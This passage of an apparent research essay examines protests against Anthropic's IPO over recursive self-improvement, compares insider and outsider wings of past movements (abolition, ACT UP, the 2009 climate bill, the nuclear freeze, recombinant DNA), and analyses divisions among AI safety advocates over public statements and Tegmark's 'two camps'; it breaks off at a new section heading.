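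The coverage only partly supports his worry about the press. AFP's headline quoted protesters saying they didn't want to die, and International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* focused on the loss of human control. The inside jokes evidently didn't stop these reporters from explaining the danger, but others wrote about a quarrel between former friends. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, called it an "acrimonious breakup", though she was describing a much longer dispute in which the protest was one episode.

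The New York protesters had no affection for Anthropic and were angrier with it than those in San Francisco, but they said less about RSI and did not produce the clear message Tadepalli wanted. The wording of the demand probably matters more than the protesters' tone. The San Francisco protesters made a clear demand, even though some of their signs were unclear.

### What is known about the staff's reaction

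Tadepalli also quoted an opinion article by Jasmine Sun, published in The New York Times the day before the protest, which reported that Amodei had urged employees to stop listening to outside activists. In the quoted passage, some employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on, and Amodei rejected the idea. Sun paraphrases him there and doesn't say who heard the remark. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises Sun's views on the company without mentioning the remark. The claim rests on one journalist's account, so advocates should treat it with some caution.

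If Amodei did say this, he probably thought activists were having some influence on his staff, since he would otherwise have had little reason to bring it up. The employees' question was also close to what Geoffrey Irving and others outside the company had proposed. But the remark would also show how a chief executive can use outside criticism to ask for loyalty. It doesn't show whether employees did as he asked, and it can't be evidence of the protest's effect because it came before the protest.

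David Krueger, who now also runs the non-profit Evitable, doubts that demonstrations influence Anthropic's employees much. He told a reporter that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". If he is right, protesters gain little by being gentle, which supports Tadepalli's conclusion for a different reason. Tadepalli thinks sympathetic employees will forgive a harsh protest, while Krueger thinks many employees aren't sympathetic enough for its tone to matter. In a company of more than 5,000 people, both could be true of different employees. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but as the company has grown, signs full of references to that community's debates will have come to mean less to the typical employee.

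The protests have not ended evaluators' access to AI companies so far. On 17 September marchers in San Francisco called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, Africanews reported. Four weeks later Anthropic agreed to give METR's evaluators employee-level access. The company had its own reasons to agree, including Amodei's public promise, so the march may have made no difference. But it did not stop Anthropic from working with outsiders who shared some of the marchers' concerns. METR had kept its distance from the protests, and Anthropic might have refused a group that had just marched.

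Some people do both. Kokotajlo has testified before Congress, and he spoke at the November rally, where he compared automated AI development to the work of a comic-book villain. The LessWrong writer Raemon took a gentler approach the day before the rally in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026), which explained why he was going. He wrote that Amodei had real convictions and that Anthropic's plan might conceivably work. He thought employees felt misjudged when critics accused them of believing alignment was easy, because they knew how hard they were working on it. He still called the company's development of AI extremely reckless.

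Raemon asked employees to use their time and influence either to argue with Anthropic's leaders or to urge politicians to pass laws that would stop every company from pursuing recursive self-improvement. Employees could do either without resigning or approving of the protest.

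## How earlier movements combined insiders and public pressure

Movements have often had one wing that bargained with powerful people and another that protested outside. The British movement against slavery, American AIDS activism, the campaign for the 2009 climate bill and the nuclear freeze campaign all had both. Biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974 soon had to deal with a worried public too. To compare these cases, it helps to ask who the campaigners' near allies were (influential people who already accepted part of their case), what the public did, how the two wings handled their disagreements, and what resulted.

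### British abolition, 1787 to 1833

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. They left slavery itself alone because they thought Parliament was more likely to restrict British shipping than to take away planters' property. Their closest allies were politicians, especially William Wilberforce, who argued their case in the House of Commons, and the prime minister, William Pitt. Thomas Clarkson did much of the work outside Parliament. He gathered evidence from sailors and, according to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*, toured Britain between 1788 and 1794 to organise petitions. Planters, merchants and shipowners sent petitions of their own.

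In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, according to Oldfield's *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (1998). That was roughly one in 25 of the population. Clarkson claimed that 300,000 families had given up West Indian sugar by the end of 1791. Most of these people couldn't vote, so they could show politicians how strongly they felt but could rarely threaten anyone's seat.

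That April the home secretary, Henry Dundas, proposed adding the word "gradually" to Wilberforce's motion for abolition. The Commons passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85, and the House of Lords then postponed the matter. Historians still disagree about Dundas. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer" of abolition, while his defenders argue that the motion would have failed without his amendment. Abolitionists at the time also found his intentions hard to judge, since a moderate ally trying to save a proposal and an opponent trying to block it may suggest the same compromise.

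War with revolutionary France made popular agitation look disloyal, and the campaign against the slave trade lost momentum for more than a decade. Insiders revived it. James Stephen, a lawyer, realised that British traders were supplying slaves to the colonies of Britain's enemies, and drafted a ban on this as a war measure. It passed in 1806 with little public debate and ended a large part of the British trade. Parliament abolished the rest in 1807. The petitions had helped make abolition respectable, but the law passed after a few people who understood Parliament had worked quietly for it.

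Slavery itself continued, and in January 1823 abolitionists founded a society in London to seek gradual emancipation. *Moral Commerce*, a history of the boycott of slave-made goods, reports that the society had more than 200 local branches by its first meeting in 1824, and that campaigners had sent Parliament nearly 800 petitions. Their leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, wanted to free the children of slaves. The foreign secretary, George Canning, thought this unworkable and offered milder measures, such as religious instruction and an end to the flogging of women. Parliament passed resolutions that had no legal force, but the planters resented even those. In August 1823 between 9,000 and 12,000 enslaved people in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, rebelled after hearing rumours that the king had freed them. Colonial troops killed or wounded more than 255.

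Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, responded with the pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She blamed the planters for the bloodshed but also thought abolitionists had been timid and far too polite. She asked why anyone should petition Parliament when consumers could make slavery unprofitable by refusing to buy slave-grown sugar. Women formed at least 73 antislavery associations between 1825 and 1833, and by 1829 those in Birmingham had canvassed the whole area door to door.

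The national society also needed the women's money. In 1830 the Birmingham association threatened to withhold its donation unless the society dropped the word "gradual" from its name, and the society agreed. Other supporters of immediate emancipation set up the Agency Committee in 1831 and paid lecturers to tour the country. They separated from the society in 1832, while Buxton kept negotiating in Parliament.

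The Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, but most had to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. The movement had demanded immediate emancipation and got a gradual version, though this was still far more than Canning had offered ten years earlier.

Campaigning was only part of the reason Britain abolished slavery. A revolt in Jamaica that began in December 1831, involving up to 60,000 enslaved people, persuaded some politicians that slavery had become too dangerous to keep. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed many of the parliamentary seats that planters had controlled. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian colonies were already in economic decline, so Britain had less to lose. Seymour Drescher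 replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade, which would mean that campaigners defeated a profitable industry.

### AIDS activists and their scientists

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987. Its members, many of whom had the disease, wanted faster access to experimental drugs. Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's AIDS research programme, became their most important ally, though he later recalled that he and the activists had at first been disgusted with each other.

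Fauci and the activists disagreed about how to test drugs. Ellen Cooper, who headed the antiviral division of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), feared that if patients could get an experimental drug anywhere, nobody would enrol in a clinical trial and doctors would never learn whether it worked. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco patients' group, answered that the restrictions were already ruining the trials. He said desperate patients lied to get in, took other medicines secretly, shared pills so that nobody received only a placebo, and dropped out. He argued that patients who could get the drug elsewhere would have no reason to do this, and that those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

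In June 1989 Fauci endorsed a "parallel track", under which patients who couldn't join a drug trial could receive the drug while the trial went on. Activists had developed the idea, and Delaney had made it attractive to researchers by showing that it would help them get the reliable data they wanted.

The sociologist Steven Epstein, who studied the movement, stressed how activists without scientific training made themselves credible to scientists. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the technical words he needed to learn. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Once activists could discuss a trial's design, researchers found it hard to ignore their arguments.

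Protest continued alongside this work. In May 1990 about 1,000 demonstrators went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, and police arrested 82 of them. Activists wanted seats on the committees that decided which drugs to study. John James, who published a newsletter on AIDS treatments, noted that this protest was harder to explain to the public than earlier ones against the FDA. People could easily picture an agency keeping medicine from dying patients, but few could judge whether scientists had chosen the right research priorities.

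In July 1991 an FDA committee voted five to two to recommend approving the drug ddI based on its effect on patients' immune cells, although nobody yet knew whether it helped patients live longer. The activists had obtained a faster decision by accepting more uncertainty. Trial results the following spring supported the decision, but Deborah Cotton, a Harvard doctor who had voted against it, still worried that relying on such indirect measures would make it harder to find out which drugs worked best.

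Access to officials also divided the movement. As The Brooklyn Rail (2021) recounts, Harrington and Peter Staley thought ACT UP's main goal was to get drugs to people with AIDS, while Maxine Wolfe and others thought the epidemic would not end without more radical changes that addressed the needs of women, minorities and the poor. According to 4Columns' review *Let the Record Show*, Sarah Schulman, a former member, argues in her history of the group that the combination of insiders and outsiders made ACT UP effective and also broke it up. Most officials were white men who dealt most easily with activists like themselves, so the activists in the meetings did not represent everyone whose protests had got them there. Some members proposed that ACT UP stop meeting government officials for six months.

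On 22 January 1992 the scientific wing left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). *TAG at Ten*, the group's own chronology, shows that it kept protesting. Five days after the split, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company in Massachusetts over the price of a medicine. In February ACT UP debated whether Staley, who had asked companies to pay for community-based trials, was colluding with them. In July TAG published a critique of the government's AIDS research, and by December it was discussing its recommendations with congressional staff. A 1993 law gave the NIH's Office of AIDS Research more control over the budget, as TAG had wanted.

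### The climate bill of 2009 to 2010

American environmental groups tried to pass a climate law by first agreeing on its terms with large companies. They favoured cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. A similar system had cut the pollution that causes acid rain at a lower cost than expected. In January 2007 groups including the Environmental Defense Fund joined more than two dozen chief executives in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Members paid $100,000 a year and negotiated a detailed proposal, which they hoped would win Republican votes because business supported it.

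The House of Representatives passed a bill along these lines in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, where it needed 60 votes, one compromise after another failed. No Republican senator would support a final version, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort without holding a vote.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the best-known explanation of the failure, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the partnership was unequal from the start. A company could bargain inside USCAP for terms that suited it while belonging to a trade association that opposed the bill. The environmental groups had to defend every compromise to hold the partnership together. They needed an agreement more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions, such as more free permits for polluters. When their partners couldn't deliver Republican votes, the groups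 had no other way to put pressure on senators.

Supporters of the cap-and-trade bill spent heavily on reaching the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had a budget of about $80–100 million a year, and another campaign had about 200 organisers in 28 states. But the public had no part in shaping the bill. Advertisements referred vaguely to green jobs and energy independence, and in May 2009 only 24% of people polled said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents made the simpler claim that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

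Skocpol compared this with the campaign for health insurance reform, which succeeded in March 2010 under the same president and Congress and during the same recession. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of trade unions, consumer groups and community organisations, spent $47 million over two years. It organised in the districts of nearly all Democrats in Congress and attacked insurance companies while other reformers negotiated with them. Its members had agreed in advance on detailed principles, including a government-run insurance plan. When it became clear that the plan wouldn't pass, the coalition dropped it and kept pressing for the rest of the bill.

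Many environmentalists instead blamed the bill's failure on the recession, or on President Obama for putting health reform first. Skocpol replied that these explanations contradict each other, since if the recession had made a law impossible, the president's priorities wouldn't have mattered. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* rejects her claim that cooperation with business was the main problem. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* argues that the bill would have passed if the recession had come at another time or if the Senate had needed only a simple majority, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy. Carbon Tax Center's *Cap-and-Trade Post-Mortems Overlook Fatal Flaw of Hide-the-Price* (2013) blames the policy itself for hiding its cost from the public, a diagnosis that suits the centre's own campaign for an open tax on carbon.

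The comparison with health reform is also imperfect. Democrats had sought health reform for decades, whereas the climate bill split Democrats from coal and oil states from the rest of the party. Skocpol also found that officials in Washington dismissed the health coalition's influence, though they had reasons to credit themselves. She is more convincing on the narrower point that, in bargaining, an advocate who relies entirely on a company to deliver votes can do very little if the company doesn't deliver them.

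### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign had the public support that USCAP lacked. Randall Forsberg, who had worked as an arms researcher, wrote its founding document in 1980. She wanted a demand that ordinary people could understand and that would still count as serious policy. The campaign's allies among insiders were members of Congress and the arms control experts who had worked on earlier treaties. In autumn 1982, voters approved freeze resolutions in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote.

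Many of the experts thought the demand was too crude. A ban on testing missiles would be fairly easy to check, but a ban on producing warheads would not. A complete freeze would also stop each side from replacing vulnerable weapons with ones more likely to survive an attack, and some experts considered such replacements important for preventing war. The critics preferred ratifying an existing treaty or negotiating specific cuts. Freeze organisers answered that years of expert negotiation had let both arsenals grow.

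Congress dealt with the disagreement by making the demand vaguer. A nuclear freeze resolution failed in the House by two votes in August 1982. A heavily amended one passed by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but it was not binding, so legislators could vote for it to please freeze supporters and still please supporters of new weapons by funding them. Later that month the House voted to fund the new MX missile, and in October the Senate set the freeze aside. The sociologist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians and established arms control groups had absorbed the movement and weakened its demand.

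Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved, but Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits antinuclear movements in several countries with pushing President Ronald Reagan towards negotiation. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), also found that public pressure had helped bring the United States into arms talks. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, when the movement was at its height. In December 1987, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles.

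Reagan's supporters credit the treaty to his military build-up and to the missiles NATO placed in Europe in 1983, which the peace movement had opposed. Gorbachev also changed Soviet policy after taking power in 1985. The freeze did little to win votes in 1984, when Walter Mondale supported it and lost 49 states. The campaign probably did more to get talks started than to determine the eventual treaty, which depended heavily on who governed the Soviet Union.

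### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to alter bacteria using a virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he put the experiment off because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they could assess the dangers. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

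Here the people doing the risky work were also calling for caution. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought the restrictions unnecessary. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for an accident, which made some of them more willing to accept rules. Most finally agreed to sort experiments by risk and match each level with precautions, including sealed laboratories and bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. It paid for much of the research, so it could withhold money from laboratories that broke the guidelines.

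The public had no part in decisions about recombinant DNA research until Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council asked for a three-month moratorium, later extended, and appointed a board of local residents to investigate. Many scientists feared that people who knew no biology would ban the work. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing it under the federal guidelines with extra safeguards, and the council made these rules law in February 1977.

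Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the board, later told the story in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Unlike people answering a poll, the residents could question experts on both sides at length. Biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so local rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

Scientists were less willing to accept national legislation. Many lobbied against the bills Congress considered in 1977, none of which passed. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers of Asilomar had kept control by treating the matter as one of laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, which would have been much harder to agree on.

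### Four ways to manage disagreement

These movements managed their disagreements in four main ways, which they often combined. Each way depended on conditions that may not hold for AI.

From 1787 to 1807, parliamentarians, petitioners and families who gave up sugar could all work to end the slave trade without agreeing on tactics. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab sees the same strength in the climate movement, whose groups use very different tactics but all want to slow and reverse warming. She told Transformer that groups worried about AI might find a common aim if they met regularly, though she wasn't sure they could.

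The disagreement among AI safety advocates is partly about the goal. Someone who wants outside evaluators in every company and someone who wants all frontier training to stop can work together for a while. But they will judge a safer model differently, because for the second person it may only help the company continue. The abolitionists faced a milder version of this problem, because they could put off their quarrel over slavery itself until they had ended the slave trade, and the second campaign could build on the first. If an intelligence explosion comes in 2027, as some AI safety advocates expect, there may not be time for a second campaign.

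In ACT UP, protesters created public pressure, and the scientific wing used it to negotiate for precise proposals. This worked best while the two groups shared members, because the negotiators knew what the protesters wanted and could explain what they had obtained. The climate campaign also divided the work, but its advertisers told the public little about what the negotiators were doing. When the bill was at risk of failing, few people outside Washington were ready to defend it.

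AIDS activists also had leverage because clinical trials need patients, and patients who distrust a trial's rules can spoil its results. Members of the public can't withhold anything comparable from an AI company, except perhaps by refusing to use its products. The company's researchers can withhold their work, so they resemble the AIDS patients more than outside protesters do. But the researchers have less incentive to use that leverage, since they are well paid to keep working, while the patients expected to die if nothing changed.

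Some movements openly separated their insiders from their outsiders. TAG could talk to drug companies without ACT UP's permission, and ACT UP could attack the companies without embarrassing TAG. The Agency Committee gave supporters of immediate emancipation similar freedom in 1832. Separation doesn't require either side to change its methods, as TAG showed when its members chained themselves to the trucks. But it can leave the outsiders with fewer people who understand the technical details, and it makes it easier to stay suspicious of the insiders.

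The wealth of AI companies increases this risk. A frontier company can offer a friendly organisation money, jobs, computing power and access to unreleased models, and the organisation may come to depend on them. ACT UP members worried about Staley's requests for much smaller sums. A separate insider group therefore needs funding that the company can't withdraw, and outsiders need some way to check what the group has agreed to.

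**A demand that both wings can support.** The parallel track gave patients drugs and offered researchers better data. The health coalition supported a bill it thought too weak because it preferred that bill to none. The public, however, united around the freeze's slogan more easily than experts united around its details. Legislators then offered a nonbinding version that nearly everyone could vote for. Parliament's resolutions of 1823 were also nonbinding.

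A common demand is most useful if insiders and public campaigners agree beforehand on the least they will accept. For a pause in AI development, that minimum might specify who verifies the pause and when it ends. The health coalition could give up its government-run plan because a weaker law would still insure millions of people. Advocates of an AI pause have less room to compromise if Alexander is right about what happens when one leading company is left out.

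### Time, visible harm and money

The conditions in which these campaigns worked also varied a great deal.

| Campaign | Time to the main result | Harm the public could see | What the target stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | 20 years | Accounts of voyages and slave sales | A profitable trade |
| British slavery | 10 years to the Act, then 4 of "apprenticeship" from 1834 | Revolts and reports of cruelty | Human property, for which Parliament paid compensation |
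| AIDS drugs | About 2 years to the parallel track | Deaths of friends and relatives | Little, since drug companies gained from faster approval |
| US climate bill | No law after 3½ years | Mostly gradual or still to come | Part of the value of fossil fuel businesses |
| Nuclear freeze | 7 years to the missile treaty, with disputed influence | The bombing of two cities in 1945 | Weapons programmes and a possible military advantage |
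| Recombinant DNA | About 2½ years to the Cambridge law | None | Some months of research |

The two quickest results came where the affected scientists and companies had little to lose. Biologists could resume their work after waiting some months for new rules, and drug companies could sell their products sooner. Slaveholders and fossil fuel companies had far more to lose, as AI companies would in a long pause. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.7 trillion at its share sale. Advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore need to win against a wealthy industry about as fast as AIDS activists won a change that drug companies liked.

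Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, draws encouragement from abolition because slavery was also deeply embedded in the economy and very expensive to end. Transformer notes that ending the slave trade took two decades, and ending slavery completely took about three more. Expense may be easier to overcome than delay, since Parliament could pay slave owners but could do nothing for the people who died while it debated.

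Visible harm probably matters because it gives people a reason to act and lets them see whether a remedy works. AIDS activists knew when a friend got a drug and whether he lived. The Hugging Face attack gave people a reason to act on AI but, as Leicht pointed out, they have no comparable way to judge a remedy. The recombinant DNA case shows that experts can sometimes act before anyone has been hurt, but a single agency funded much of that work and there was hardly an industry yet. Frontier AI companies answer mainly to investors, so no funding agency has the same power over them.

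### Why famous cases mislead

Learning whether it helps to combine insiders with public pressure requires comparing how often winning and losing movements did so. People who look for lessons from history usually start with movements they have heard of, most of which won. Suppose that 80 of every 100 campaigns use both insiders and public pressure, and that the combination makes no difference to their chances. About 80% of the winners will still have used both, so someone who studied only the winners might wrongly conclude that the combination caused their success.

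William Gamson tried to avoid this problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by sampling 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, including many now forgotten. About two-fifths of them collapsed without achieving anything. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents almost always failed, and groups that split into factions did much worse than those that stayed together. This might count against open separation, although losing campaigns are also more likely to quarrel, so the splits may have been a result of failure as much as a cause. TAG, by contrast, left a movement that had already won a good deal.

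Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same groups in 1980 and found that, for those that didn't try to replace their opponents, organisation and tactics made little difference to whether they eventually succeeded. Timing mattered more, because these groups tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson disputed this, and 53 groups are too few to settle the question.

The climate bill and the nuclear freeze make the five cases here less one-sided, but even these were unusually large campaigns that attracted scholars. Small groups that failed early left few records. Asilomar is also hard to judge because it is considered a success partly because no epidemic followed. The precautions may have prevented one, or the experiments may have been safer than Berg and his colleagues feared. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 as scientists came to believe the experiments were safer.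 If several years passed without a disaster after a pause in AI development, supporters and critics could similarly disagree about whether the pause had prevented one.

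## How AI safety groups handle their own disagreements

AI safety groups have looked for shared demands mainly by writing short public statements, which people can sign without joining an organisation or agreeing on tactics. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed one alongside people who opposed any race to build superintelligence. No head of a US frontier company signed another such statement in October 2025, largely because of its wording.

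### Two statements compared

Signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement agreed that the world should give "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included executives from Microsoft and Google but no leaders from Meta.

The Future of Life Institute released the later statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until two conditions are met.

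| | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Nobody in particular | "We call for" |
| What should happen | "Mitigating the risk" | "A prohibition" |
| What it applies to | "Extinction from AI" | "The development of superintelligence" |
| When it ends | No end point | After "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" |
| What a company head gives up by agreeing | Nothing specific | A goal that several companies have announced |

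The word "mitigating" fits almost any remedy. An executive can use it to describe building superintelligence before a less careful rival does, and a protester can use it to describe shutting down the executive's company. The word "prohibition" rules out the executive's remedy.

The introductions to the two statements mostly differ but share one phrase. The 2023 organisers wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took the most severe risks seriously, as quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. The 2025 introduction uses the same phrase about those who "oppose a rush to superintelligence".

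Extinction is also less prominent in the 2025 statement, which mentions it only in the introduction, at the end of a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. It was the subject of the 2023 sentence. The change probably made it easier for Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and several evangelical leaders to sign the same text. The 2025 organisers named a remedy, which the 2023 organisers had not done, and let people sign for their own reasons.

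The 2023 statement on AI extinction did not specify a remedy, which had advantages. The organisers hoped to make existential risk a respectable topic of discussion, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement. The heads of three AI companies signed, which helped because sceptics could no longer say that only outsiders worried about extinction. But legislators could not tell from the statement whether the signatories wanted the companies to continue their work.

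The 2025 statement also leaves a disagreement open. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several signatories on what they had signed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, described what researchers must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. If scientists came to agree that they could build superintelligence safely, Bengio might support going ahead, but Moore presumably would not.

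The statement's introduction defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's announcement sets the threshold at "most" of them. A prohibition on superintelligence would cover a system that beat everyone at 70% of cognitive tasks under the second definition but not the first.

### Why company heads and their staff didn't sign

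Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says he personally invited the heads of all the US frontier companies to sign the 2025 statement and that none did. He considered this useful because the statement separated people whom the 2023 one had brought together. But some people didn't sign for reasons that had little to do with wanting a race.

An OpenAI employee replied to Tegmark that nobody had an agreed definition of superintelligence, or of how developing it differs from developing AI in general. The employee expected a prohibition to drive the work into secret, and thought this would be terrible for safety. A signer of the 2023 statement would gladly have signed the condition about scientific consensus but objected to the one about public support, arguing that majorities had opposed many things that turned out well. Tegmark also heard from a person at a leading company who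 agreed with the statement and feared for his career.

Tegmark suggested that such people write to him privately and promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues, such as five or ten, did the same. Nobody would then have to go first, which is also the purpose of a conditional pause. The OpenAI employee thought the fear was misplaced and knew of no colleague who had suffered for supporting SB 1047. Still, a missing signature is weak evidence of what an ordinary employee believes, because fear may explain it. It is better evidence of what a chief executive believes, since he has less reason to fear for his job.

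### Alliances that depend on an ambiguous word

The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the general problem in July 2023. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* describes informal conversations in which he asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". He remembered 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and sensing where one's limbs are. Over 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised. Nearly all of them valued consciousness, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection without noticing that they disagreed about which beings are conscious.

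Critch called this a conflationary alliance, an alliance that people form by using the same word for different things. A word with more meanings lets more people join. Members also tend to resist defining the word, since a clear definition would split them into factions. His evidence about consciousness is thin, as one reviewer complained, because he took few notes and reported his interviewees' answers from memory. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the interviews, and Critch listed "safety" and "alignment" among other words that might work the same way.

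People who work on AI safety can mean different things by "safety". At a frontier company, it often means that a model refuses to help build a weapon and behaves as its developers intend. Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence thinks no amount of such work makes the company's plan safe. Both can say that they work on AI safety, go to the same conferences and apply to the same donors. The 2023 statement on extinction risk is a slightly different case, because its signatories probably meant much the same thing by "extinction" but disagreed about how to prevent it.

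In a later introduction to the idea, *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch describes a constant tension between clarifying the concept and keeping everyone on the same team. He did not conclude that people should avoid such alliances, but his rule is to build on an ambiguous word only where he is willing to say openly that people mean different things by it. An organiser can easily follow this rule, for example by adding to a statement a line on what its signatories have not agreed on. Neither the 2023 sentence nor the 2025 one has such a line.

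### Tegmark's two camps

Soon after the 2025 statement, Tegmark argued that people who call themselves part of the AI safety community had split into two camps. Those in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think competition, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Those in Camp B say "don't race", because they expect the result to be uncontrollable or to lead to tyranny, human disempowerment or extinction.

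Tegmark also thought that Camp A tended to support voluntary commitments, while Camp B wanted binding standards like those for medicines, which a company must prove safe before selling. He complained that most people, including senior decision-makers, saw only a choice between being for or against AI. He had deliberately left the statement's terms loose, expecting experts to settle the legal wording once there was political will for a ban.

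The link between camps and policies has since become less clear-cut. Amodei runs a company that is racing to develop AI, yet in November 2026 he proposed letting regulators block the training of dangerous models inside companies. That standard would be binding, though critics doubt how hard Anthropic will push for it.

Several readers objected that Tegmark was encouraging factions. He asked in his title which side people were on, and one reader replied that this made them defend an identity instead of examining a particular belief. Another said he belonged to a group Tegmark had left out, people who want global coordination, also want safety work in case it fails, and think a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Scott Alexander holds roughly this position and fits neither camp.

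An informal online poll of effective altruists suggests that many others fall between the camps. Of the 39 voters, 13% opposed ever building AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted one if a particular event occurred or a threshold was crossed. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up AI development in a safe American lab. The sample was tiny, and a critic pointed out that it included none of the movement's large donors, whose views matter more.

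### Two plans instead of two camps

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 reply to Tegmark, divides AI safety work, rather than the people doing it, into two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can work on one plan and still hope the other succeeds. The post's author was pessimistic about alignment and was moving to Plan 1, but feared that asking people to pick a side would push sincere Plan 2 researchers closer to colleagues who were in the race for status and had convinced themselves it was necessary.

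The post also argues that a donor who thinks Plan 2 is likelier to work may still do more good by giving an extra dollar to Plan 1, because Plan 2 already receives far more funding. Suppose that doubling the spending on Plan 2 would do four times as much good as doubling the spending on Plan 1, but that Plan 2 receives $95 million and Plan 1 only $5 million. An extra dollar increases the smaller budget by a much larger proportion. The benefits are 4/95 for Plan 2 and 1/5 for Plan 1, so the dollar does nearly five times as much good in Plan 1. These figures are invented, and the result depends on returns falling as budgets grow, but the example shows why a donor can approve of both plans.

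Some readers thought this view too optimistic. One argued that the plans trade off directly, because a person who isn't trying to stop the race and feels fairly confident about alignment will want to go faster. Anthropic's position illustrates the conflict. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company wants the world to have the option of a verifiable global slowdown, but thinks that stopping alone would only change who leads. So it keeps building better models until there is an agreement, and its rivals try to match them.

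Another reader defended Tegmark's bluntness. He did not think members of Camp A were immoral, but he believed that their policy would kill everyone, that the other camp's would not, and that people had to hear this. He also thought a shared label lets a company present its own proposal as the safety community's. This is a real danger for officials with little time to study the subject. If a lobbyist tells a senator that AI safety experts support a bill, the senator needs to know whether those experts think the companies should continue.

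Much of the disagreement is about facts, which neither set of labels can settle. In the comments on the post, one person listed reasons why people who understood the case for pessimism still didn't accept it. They thought AI systems might remain willing to accept correction if developers kept their abilities below a certain level, and progress might be gradual enough to give warning. They also thought a long pause might become unstable, and governments might refuse to agree to one until they saw a frightening demonstration. The commenter found these people sincere, and was less than 75% confident that any of their points was wrong. A critic answered that anyone with funding and influence who claims that safe AGI is achievable should have to defend the claim in public against strong technical objections. That seems fair, and it would do more to settle the disagreement than asking people which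 camp they belong to.

### Separate organisations and informal meetings

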